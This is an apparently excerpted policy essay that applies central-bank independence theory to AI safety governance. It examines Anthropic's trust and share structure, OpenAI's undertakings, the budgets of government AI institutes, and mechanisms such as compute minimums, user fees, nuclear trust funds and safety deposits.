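Rogoff proved that a government does best by its own standards when it appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, but not only about inflation. Similarly, a safety body that cared only about safety would block useful AI models along with dangerous ones.

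### When the government takes the decision back

Rogoff assumed that the government would leave its banker alone. Susanne Lohmann dropped that assumption in 1992 and let the government override the bank at a price, the override cost. Call this cost $K$, and let $G$ be what the government would gain by setting policy itself. It overrides when

$$G > K$$

This corresponds to the condition $qC \geq B$, with $K$ replacing the penalty $C$ and $G$ replacing the gain $B$. Everyone notices when a government overrules its central bank, so $q$ is 1.

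With the conservative banker from the table, suppose people expect inflation of 0.67% and an override carries a penalty of 4. If there is no shock, overriding would reduce the government's loss by only 0.9, so the government leaves the bank alone. After a shock of 4, twice the typical size, overriding would reduce the loss by 5.6, which is more than the penalty. The banker would normally respond to this shock by setting inflation at 1.67%, while the government wants 3.33%. But the banker anticipates the override and raises inflation to about 1.92%. This lowers the government's gain from overriding to 4, which only matches the penalty, so the government no longer has a reason to override.

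The bank is therefore independent in ordinary times and gives way a little in emergencies. Lohmann showed that governments do best when they can override the bank, but not too easily. If overriding is too easy, people expect it and the old inflation returns, but if it is impossible, nobody can correct the bank in a disaster.

Her model also implies that an independent body's strength is hard to judge from outside. In equilibrium, the government never overrides the bank, because the bank always yields just enough to prevent it. A long record without overrides may mean either that the body is strong or that it has learned what its government will tolerate.

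Britain's Bank of England Act 1998 contains a mechanism of this kind. The Treasury can direct monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used the power.

### What the record of central banks supports

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This correlation doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation, since a public that hates inflation may demand both low inflation and an independent bank. Britain provides more direct evidence. When the new Labour government announced in May 1997 that it would let the Bank of England set interest rates, the bond market's measure of expected long-term inflation fell within days,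 before Parliament had changed the law.

Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation moves the problem without solving it. He was mainly criticising contracts that penalise a central banker for inflation. The government has to enforce such a contract but is also the party that wants more inflation, so it will be tempted to waive the penalty. Other forms of delegation have a similar weakness, because whoever hands over a decision can usually take it back.

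Turkey's central bank was independent by law, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors in less than two years between 2019 and 2021, each with a single decree. He did so largely because they would not keep interest rates as low as he wanted. The bank then cut rates while inflation was rising, and by October 2022 prices were more than 85% higher than a year before.

Despite McCallum's objection, delegation helps if it moves the temptation to a place where giving in is harder or more damaging. A finance minister who controls interest rates can cut them in an afternoon, whereas one who must first amend the Bank of England Act has to find parliamentary time and defend the change in public while investors watch. McCallum's argument does show that the legal form of independence matters only through $K$, so the useful thing to know about any AI body is how difficult or damaging it would be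 to ignore.

Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that politicians are deterred from interfering with a central bank mostly by political opposition rather than by law. Banks and other lenders lose when inflation erodes what borrowers owe them. Where these lenders are politically strong, they defend the central bank, and politicians leave it alone. In a comparison of industrial countries, Posen found that his measure of financial opposition to inflation predicted inflation rates, and that legal independence explained little once he accounted for this opposition. The mechanism is plausible, but the measure is indirect. It relies on features such as a federal system of government and banks' freedom to enter other financial businesses, so it may pick up other differences between countries.

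Something similar happened in Britain in September 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts and declined to publish a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the public finances. Investors sold government bonds, government borrowing costs jumped, and within a month the chancellor had been sacked and the prime minister had announced her resignation. The tax cuts would have worried investors anyway, but withholding the forecast made things worse, and bypassing the office damaged the government even though no one took it to court.

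AI safety has no equivalent of the bondholders. The people it protects are scattered and mostly inattentive, as Olson's argument predicts, and the investors who watch AI companies every day tend to want more revenue. An independent safety body will need some other group that notices when its decisions are ignored and can impose penalties.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson (2008) studied where making central banks independent reduced inflation. They found that it did so mainly in countries where courts, legislatures and other institutions placed moderate constraints on the people in power. In countries with weak constraints, central banks became independent in law but not in practice. Countries with strong constraints mostly had inflation under control already, so the reform changed little. By analogy, an independent trust would do most good at a company whose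 managers cannot simply ignore it but would not have spent the money on safety without it.

"When Does Policy Reform Work?" also reports signs of a "seesaw effect". In countries where central bank independence reduced inflation, government spending tended to rise afterwards. Politicians who had rewarded supporters by printing money seem to have found another way to do it. The evidence for this is thinner than for the main result, but a similar shift could undermine a rule that protects only one kind of safety spending. For example, a developer that cannot cut its safety researchers' compute may stop replacing the researchers who leave.

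### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic comes closest to the central-bank model. Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2026. When Anthropic announced the appointment, he said that how AI's potential plays out would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

The trust's main power is to choose directors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority is four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company has five classes of shares with different rights.

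| Share class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters only |
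| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes unless the law requires them |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders cannot use these votes to elect the four directors chosen by the trust, but they can elect the other three and defeat any shareholder proposal.

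The arrangement lasts as long as enough founders stay. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become much more powerful once the founders leave.

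### What the listing changed

When Anthropic first described the trust, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it planned for the trust's power to choose directors to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in a review of the trust's influence that it reached that point on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. This happened before the listing and did not depend on it.

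The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were new and were meant to protect Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders. Without the special share, the company would have sold votes along with its stock when it listed on November 19, 2026.

So even after the listing, public investors who wanted to cut safety research and release the next model sooner could not vote out Anthropic's management. That removes one of the pressures on safety spending that an ordinary listed company would face. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its models were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."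 His voting rights do make it easier to resist investors.

They do not hold the founders to the promise. Amodei's words were firmer than the company's policy, since version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the unilateral pause nine months earlier. The founders can also decide later what counts as confidence, and they have a financial interest in growth. Each holds roughly 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens that interest considerably, but each would still keep shares worth about $4 billion.

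The listing also made it easier to sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance. In an unlisted company, they need to own 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's offer price would be about $22 billion worth. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which a charity or a wealthy critic could afford.

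Such a lawsuit would probably fail if its only complaint were a small safety budget. The statute protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board could well meet that test if it heard from its safety team and discussed the budget before halving it.

### Who can change the trust

The harder it is to rewrite the trust's powers, the harder it is to override the trust. Under the 2023 design, most changes needed the agreement of both the trustees and the board, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic defended the stockholders' override as a safeguard for an experiment that might go wrong. That was reasonable, because without it nobody could have removed a trust that behaved badly.

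According to thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing, the new share classes moved that power to the founders and employees together. He notes that employees' special votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. That probably makes an override harder, because the people with the most votes would be those who gave up the most money for the company's stated mission. Changing the trust's powers at a listed company would also attract attention from regulators, journalists and customers.

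$K$ is therefore substantial when management wants to weaken the trust and staff object. It is low when founders and staff agree, and they might well agree when it matters most, for example if they all believed that a rival was about to overtake them.

Outsiders have little power to defend the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. The founding terms gave no such right to the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues can regularly reconsider them. This keeps them accountable to one another but gives them less security than a central banker with a long fixed term.

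### Whether the trust controls safety budgets

Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the trust does not set strategy or manage the company from day to day. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. The trust has no disclosed power to approve a safety budget or require a minimum share of compute for safety.

If management cut safety compute from 6% of AI research compute to 3%, the trustees would first have to learn of it, perhaps from the compute accounts that Anthropic has begun to publish. They could then complain to the directors they had chosen. If the directors did nothing, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could order the chief executive to reverse the cut or appoint a new one. This might take months, and a model can go from training to release in less time.

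The threat could still do some good before anyone used it. In Lohmann's model the bank gives way a little to avoid an override, and Anthropic's management might likewise keep safety spending high enough not to provoke the trustees. But that depends on the trustees caring enough about this budget to sack directors of a company worth around $2 trillion. Rogoff's solution works because the banker has unusual preferences, whereas Anthropic's trustees only have to be free of a financial stake. The trustees are Bernanke, the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist, with one seat empty. Thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The founders may care more about AI safety than the trustees do, in which case the trust would add little to the founders' resolve.

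KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that two directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They are better placed than the trustees to question a budget. The article also reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominations and governance committee, whose seats the stock exchange's usual rules would reserve for independent directors.

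Anthropic's founders used the trust to bind the company's investors while leaving themselves mostly free. Under the override test, the trust's decisions about directors are fairly hard to override. But the trust makes no decisions about safety spending, so management can cut it without consequence until the trustees act.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

A decision by OpenAI's board has already been overridden once. On November 17, 2023, the board of the charity that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and a pending share sale that would have made many of them rich was in doubt. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who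 had voted to remove him left the board.

This resembles the problem Posen described. The group with the most power to punish anyone sided with the chief executive, so it punished the independent body. Staff at Anthropic may instead side with the independent body, and giving employees votes there relies on their doing so, but nobody has tested this.

In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and held about 26% of its shares, then worth around $130 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the conversion. They agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions.

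Several of these concern safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and it can require safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but does not sit on that board.
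- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

These undertakings are more external than anything in Anthropic's structure, because OpenAI gave them to public officials it cannot dismiss. OpenAI could not quietly repeal them the way it could shrink the Superalignment team's compute. If it broke them, an attorney general could sue, and the restructuring itself would be open to challenge.

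The committee's power to stop a release may also have more effect on spending than the Anthropic trust's power over directors. A developer that expects the committee to block an unsafe model has a commercial reason to pay for safety work in advance, since every week of delay costs revenue. Drug companies pay for clinical trials for the same reason. The incentive exists only if the committee is willing to block a release.

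There is some reason to doubt that. When the company restructured, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised to have at least two such directors within a year, but most of the foundation's directors would still sit on both boards. The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate, because blocking a release would lower the value of its large shareholding in the company. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. The committee also failed to step in during the Hugging Face break-in.

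The attorneys general face limits as well. Neither set of conditions fixes a fine for a breach, so a court would have to decide on a remedy. Both offices are elected, and both were on the ballot in November 2026. An attorney general with little interest in AI may prefer to spend a small staff's time on other cases. None of the conditions mentions a sum of money, a number of researchers or a share of compute. OpenAI could therefore cut its long-term safety research by half and still comply, as long as its next model satisfied the committee.

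### Public institutes and the yearly budget

Governments have created safety bodies of their own. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. They test advanced models and study their risks. Both began in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes, and each has since changed its name under a new government.

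| Date | Funding decision | Who was in power |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK: £100 million to start a taskforce, which became the institute that November | Conservatives |
| November 2023 | UK: a promise to keep the 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, if the need remained | Conservatives |
| March 2024 | US: up to $10 million for the year | A Democratic president and a divided Congress |
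| July 2024 | US: a further $10 million from a federal technology fund | The same |
| March 2025 | US: Congress extends existing budgets, without the roughly $48 million increase that President Biden had requested | Republicans |
| 2025–26 | UK: about £66 million for the year | Labour |
| June 2025 | UK: about £240 million over the next spending period | Labour |
| January 2026 | US: up to $10 million for the year | Republicans |

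The American sums are tiny for the task. $10 million would pay for five days of Anthropic's safety compute at the rate estimated earlier.

In Britain, the institute sits inside a government department. Ministers decide its share of the department's money, within limits that the Treasury sets every few years and Parliament approves annually. In the United States, Congress decides its counterpart's funding each year, and the Commerce Department can shift priorities within what Congress allows. Neither body has a board that could refuse an instruction, and neither was created by a law that a government would have to repeal. In late 2024 Labour's technology secretary said he would legislate to make the British institute independent of ministers, but the government did not introduce the bill in 2025.

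Changes of government have had different effects in the two countries. Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the institute's funding at roughly the level it inherited. But in August it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £500 million for a shared AI research facility, saying that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. It revived the larger project, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, after a delay of almost a year.

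In the United States, the institute's director left soon after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre kept about the same small budget and went on testing models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

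This looks a lot like Lohmann's accommodating banker. Neither government abolished its institute, and each institute came to do more of what its government wanted. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That may have been a sensible choice, and it may also be why the budget held up, since a body that works on national security acquires defenders in the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, who have more influence over a finance ministry than AI researchers do.

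When the institute's funding depends on a yearly vote, overriding it takes almost no effort. A government that wants to overrule the Bank of England has to take a visible step that Parliament must approve, but it can reduce AI testing just by asking for less money, or by holding the sum steady while salaries and computing costs rise. In the United States it doesn't even have to do that, because the money runs out unless Congress acts. The institute's supporters therefore have to win every year, since a single loss is enough to cut its funding.

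The vote also comes too late to protect the work from the people it may embarrass. Suppose an institute found a dangerous flaw in a model that the government was using to promote its economic record. The institute's managers might soften the report without any pressure from ministers, because they would know that their next budget request was going to those same ministers.

Annual budgets do not always lead to cuts. The British institute has had more stable funding than many statutory bodies, and a legislature should be able to stop paying for something that does not work. But that stability depends on each new government agreeing with the last one, and a commitment device is supposed to work when they disagree. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem because it pays its costs from its own income, mostly interest on the bonds it holds, so it can pay its staff without a vote from Congress.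 Regulators funded by fees from the companies they supervise have a weaker form of this protection.

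## Putting the money out of reach: required shares, fees, trust funds and bonds

A safety budget that needs a new vote every year can be diverted to other uses at each vote. A developer or government can instead give up control of the money when it makes the promise. The mildest way is earmarking, which reserves a stream of money for one purpose by law or contract. A trust fund goes further because someone else holds the money. These arrangements help satisfy the condition $qC \geq B$ mainly by shrinking $B$, since a developer or government gains little by going back on its promise if it cannot spend the money.

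| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the money | What releases it | Who can still take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required share of compute | The developer's customers or its capability research | The developer | The developer's own safety work | The developer, if nobody notices |
| US drug-review fees | Drug companies | The regulator | A yearly act of Congress, if public funding stays above a minimum | Congress |
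| US nuclear decommissioning trusts | Plant owners and their customers | An outside trustee | The cost of dismantling the plant | The owner, with the regulator's permission |
| US Nuclear Waste Fund | Nuclear utilities and their customers | The US Treasury | A yearly vote in Congress | Congress, by leaving it unspent |
| Forfeitable deposit | The developer | A bank or public body | Proof that the developer kept its promise | Whoever judges the proof |

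### A required share of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the most detailed plan for reserving an AI developer's resources. The US government would require leading developers to use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Safety would get at least five-sixths of the compute that did not go to customers, far more than the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

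The safety minimum would start at about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. It would rise once the rules worked. Outside auditors would check the shares, and companies would have to publish the safety work or give the compute to non-profit researchers.

The minimum for customers lets a developer keep earning money while it slows down. But a developer could get around it by paying another firm to generate training data with the developer's models and then buying the data back. The plan would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' use of the models.

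The full shares would apply from a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The group recommends testing a safety minimum of 5–20% before then.

A required percentage is crude, but a government would find it hard to use against one company it disliked, because the same figure applies to all of them. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a legal limit on the risk each company may run. Most of the delay from fixed shares comes while models are still fairly weak, and the group thinks delay is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research.

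Under this plan, the developer keeps the chips. If Congress repealed the minimum, the developer could move its safety compute to a new model the same day, except for any compute it had already given away.

### Who should give up the compute

Compute for a larger safety share must come from serving customers or from capability research, and Gan asks which of the two would have to give up less for the same gain in safety. The model covers an 18-month period that begins at Automated Coder. In the reference case, the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. A regulator tries to lower that chance without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in the period (about two months' worth) or delaying any capability by more than a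 year.

The risk in any month is

$$\lambda = \left(h + k\dot{F}\right)e^{-S}$$

where $h$ is the danger of living with models of the current capability for another month, $k$ is the danger of each step up, $\dot{F}$ is the speed of progress and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety knowledge scales down both kinds of danger. It builds up faster when the safety share $s$ is larger, but with diminishing returns. Relative to the reference case, its speed is

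$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/5\%}$$

Half of the learning therefore happens without any dedicated compute, and tripling the share raises the speed by only a little over a third.

If all of the compute for extra safety work comes from customers' share, the limit on lost services lets the safety share rise from 5% to 14.8%, leaving customers with 35.2%. The modelled risk then falls from 75% to 57.7%. It falls to 51% if the developer uses the safety compute early, starting with more than a third of its total compute and returning to 5% halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work protects against more of the danger ahead, and it takes less service away from customers because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

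These percentages come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's illustration. The model also assumes that safety research works. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The AI Futures Project had given roughly that figure for a legal limit on risk, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause. When the reference risk is 25% instead, the early-weighted plan reduces it to about 14%.

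Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay new models. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. A point taken from research therefore lowers the risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers. However, it also makes customers wait longer for the chips that capability research will free up when it ends, so the better source depends on how much of that compute customers could use. In the baseline, the compute should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the period is over, and from both customers and capability research if they could use less.

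The current split of compute also matters. Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, a developer loses less by taking compute for safety from that research than from customers, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so by this rule the compute for safety should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

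The AI Futures Project's minimums also take compute from capability research, and they take much more of it. In Gan's model, research speed varies with the square root of the compute used. By that formula, cutting research from 50% to 5% of compute would stretch the 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which would reduce the total to about 28 months. Gan limits the delay to one year, to represent a rival about a year behind. The 15-month delay would exceed that limit, but the 10-month delay would not.

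If a developer takes compute for safety from serving customers, businesses that depend on its models will object to rationing or higher prices, and investors will object to lost revenue. If it takes the compute from capability research, research leaders will object, as will executives and officials who fear falling behind a rival company or China. Gan infers from Anthropic's description of itself as "first and foremost a research lab", and from its unmet demand, that it already gives up sales to keep compute in research. Such a company would probably meet a safety minimum by serving fewer customers. A law that sets only a safety share allows this. If the law also set a minimum for serving customers, the developer would have to cut capability research instead.

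### Choosing a share before anyone knows what works

Legislators would have to set the share in law without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tested fixed shares against 13 versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work did not also advance capability, the best fixed rule left the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the level a fully informed regulator could have achieved with a constant share. Better information would barely have changed how the regulator ranked the shares it could afford.

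The loss reached 5.9 points when safety work also advanced capability. In that case, development finishes sooner and costs customers less, so an informed regulator would have required more safety work. A legislature would therefore gain more from learning which safety projects also advance capability than from learning exactly how productive safety research is.

In the baseline, keeping the share constant raises the risk more than ignorance does. A constant customer-funded share leaves the risk almost 7 percentage points higher than an early-weighted one, and a simple schedule avoids most of that increase. Setting aside about 26% for safety during the first 30% of the climb in capability, and 5% after that, gives a risk of 52%. Such a schedule would also collect most of the compute before competition made it most tempting to break the promise. It conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan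 to start at 5% and increase the share, unless the trial period ends before the dangerous models arrive.

### Drug-review fees and the minimum public budget

American drug companies pay for most of the work of reviewing their products. Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) start charging them in 1992 because slow reviews kept drugs from patients and delayed sales. The danger was that Congress would cut the agency's own budget in response. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), the law therefore contains conditions, known as triggers, meant to make the fees add to public money instead of replacing it.

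The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* sets out three conditions that must hold every year:

- Congress must give the agency at least as much for salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The minimum for 2025 was $1.59 billion, and Congress provided $3.52 billion.
- The agency must spend at least as much public money on drug review as in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. The minimum was $288 million, and it spent $399 million.
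- Congress must approve the amount of the fees in that year's spending law.

If public funding for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) falls below a set minimum, the agency must return the fees it has collected, according to *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF. The fees came to about $1.46 billion in 2025, so a cut that took public funding slightly below the minimum could remove far more money for reviews than Congress saved.

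The fees have not replaced the public money. After inflation, the agency's public spending on drug review was 39% higher in 2025 than in 1997. Yet almost all of the growth in total spending on drug review came from company fees, which rose from 7% of the cost in 1993 to 77% in 2025. The record doesn't establish that the triggers protected the budget. Congress could have cut the agency's general funding by more than half in 2025 without breaching the minimum, so something else must have kept the funding so far above it.

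Drug companies probably deserve part of the credit. They cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval and lose money when the agency is short of reviewers, so they lobby for its budget. Bondholders have a similar financial interest in protecting a central bank.

The arrangement faced a hard test in April 2025, when the Trump administration began laying off about 3,500 of the agency's staff. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, reported fears inside the agency that it would breach the triggers within months. Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025) reported that the layoffs included many of the analysts who set the fees and negotiate them with industry. The separate programme for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, seemed closest to failing. Citeline's *Missing BsUFA Revenue Trigger Could Open US FDA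 Staff To Criminal Penalty* explained that the agency might have had to return money it had already spent.

The drug programme met all its conditions that year, but a rule that protects one kind of spending can push cuts onto others. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* cites agency sources who said that, under the House's budget for 2026, the FDA might have to keep drug-review spending above its minimum by cutting work that fees don't support. The general minimum would also have allowed a large cut. *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition* (Mezher, 2025) reports that the administration asked for $3.2 billion from Congress and $3.6 billion in fees for 2026. That $3.2 billion was still about twice the 2025 minimum.

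Congress has already loosened a trigger after missing it. Its funding for the review of medical devices fell short in 2003 and 2004, which should have ended the device fees. Instead, in 2005 Congress repealed the condition for those two years and allowed shortfalls of up to 1% for the next three.

Congress can also stop an agency from spending fees that companies have already paid. The automatic budget cuts of 2013 froze about $85 million of the FDA's fees until Congress released them the following year. The FDA still holds almost $79 million in drug fees that it isn't allowed to spend, because in some earlier years it collected more than the spending laws allowed.

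In return for paying, the companies negotiate the FDA's performance goals every five years, such as how quickly it must finish a review. Congress has generally accepted these deals unchanged. The current authority expires in September 2027, and the next agreement is due in Congress by January 15. Critics worry that reviewers who depend on these fees will be less impartial. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed their data, but the incentive is real because the companies are paying for speed.

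A government could apply the same rule to an AI testing institute by charging developers a fee that it could collect only while it kept up its own funding for the institute. Developers would have little reason to defend that funding, because they need nobody's permission to release a model in the United States and a poorly funded institute would not delay their sales. Some might prefer to see it close. The fee would lead developers to lobby for the institute only if they needed its approval, and they would then press it to work fast.

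### Why one nuclear fund paid for its job and the other did not

The owner of an American nuclear plant must eventually dismantle it, decades after the plant stops earning money. Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required owners to show that they will have the money to do this. Most pay into a trust while the plant is running, usually with money collected from electricity customers. An outside trustee holds the fund separately from the owner's other assets. The owner can withdraw small sums for planning, and the rest after closing the plant and filing a detailed cost estimate. The owner must report on the fund at least every two years and make up any shortage.

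These trusts together held more than $60 billion by the early 2020s. They are not perfectly safe. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up for investment losses. In 2015, over Vermont's objections, it let Entergy use money from the Vermont Yankee plant's trust to look after spent fuel. But the trusts have paid for the work they were meant for. Maine Yankee closed in 1997, and its owners had demolished it by 2005.

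Sixty casks of spent fuel are still under guard there, because a different fund was supposed to pay for their removal. In 1982 Congress made utilities pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into that fund, the Nuclear Waste Fund at the US Treasury. The fees came to about $750 million a year. In exchange, the government signed contracts to start taking the utilities' spent fuel by January 31, 1998.

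The government has not taken any of the fuel it promised to take in 1998. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for permanent storage, and it confirmed the choice in 2002, but Nevada fought it throughout. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and Congress stopped paying for it. The utilities' customers kept paying the fee until 2014.

The utilities won nearly every important case in court:

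- In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to begin taking the fuel in 1998 whether or not it had a permanent store.
- In 1997 the same court barred the government from excusing its delay on the ground that it had nowhere to put the fuel.
- In 2000 another appeals court allowed the utilities to sue for damages.
- In 2002 a third ruled that the government could not pay those damages out of the Waste Fund.
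- In 2013 the court that had heard the first two cases told the energy secretary to propose ending the fee, since the government no longer had a credible plan for the waste.

By 2023 the fund held more than $45 billion, including interest. The government had also paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages and expected to owe at least $30 billion more.

The outcomes differed partly because of who could release the money. An owner that dismantles its plant can draw on the trust without asking a legislature. Spending from the Waste Fund required a vote in Congress every year, and the budget rules discouraged one. The fees made the federal deficit look smaller, while spending them counted against annual limits shared with other programmes, so members of Congress who left the fund alone had more to spend elsewhere.

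The damages were certain and large, so $qC$ was nominally high. But they came from a permanent account that pays court judgments against the government without a vote, so no member of Congress had to cut a favoured programme to pay them. The penalty fell on taxpayers when it needed to fall on the people making the decision.

Even an independent trustee could not have made Nevada accept a nuclear waste store. A plant owner can dismantle a plant on its own land, but a waste store needs a site where local people will accept it. Finland kept its waste fees in a separate fund, made the plant owners responsible for the work, and gave the host municipality a veto. The owners' joint company has built a permanent store at Onkalo. Local consent may have mattered as much as the design of the fund.

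An AI safety trust would therefore need trustees who can pay researchers as soon as they qualify, under rules set in advance and without a yearly vote. The trust should also hold assets other than the developer's shares, because OpenAI's foundation, which holds shares in OpenAI, risks a loss whenever it delays a release. The developer's finance staff would resist handing over cash that could buy chips, and a government treasury would dislike giving up control of part of its budget.

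### Deposits that a developer can lose

In 1990 the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that companies starting risky projects deposit enough money to cover the worst likely environmental damage. The companies would get the money back as they showed the damage would be smaller. An AI version could require a developer to deposit money with a bank and recover it each year by proving it had spent as much on safety as it promised. No government requires this of AI developers, and few people have worked out how it would operate.

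If a developer has to prove its compliance to recover a deposit, the money stays locked up when the regulator does nothing, so the developer has a reason to produce the evidence. With a fine, somebody first has to bring a case, so a timid or busy regulator never collects it.

The deposit would cost the developer money even if it behaved perfectly. If the developer could earn 10% on the money in its own business and the deposit paid 4%, locking up $1 billion would cost it $60 million a year. A company that spends more than $5 billion on research every six months could afford that, but a small developer might not. Large companies would probably ask to give a written guarantee instead of cash.

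Coal mining shows that a company's guarantee of its own obligations is worth least when the company is in trouble. Since 1977, American law has required mining companies to post a bond before they dig, so that there will be money to restore the land. Some states let large companies back this obligation with their own financial strength alone. Wyoming had accepted such a guarantee from Alpha Natural Resources for $411 million of restoration work when the company went bankrupt in 2015. The settlement gave the state a priority claim for $61 million.

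A proposal called the Windfall Clause asks developers to give up money they don't yet have. Each would promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out how this could make a race safer. Their model builds on earlier work in which firms can save time by skipping safety. The firm that wins chooses a level of safety, meaning the chance of avoiding disaster, equal to

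$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\lambda e}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

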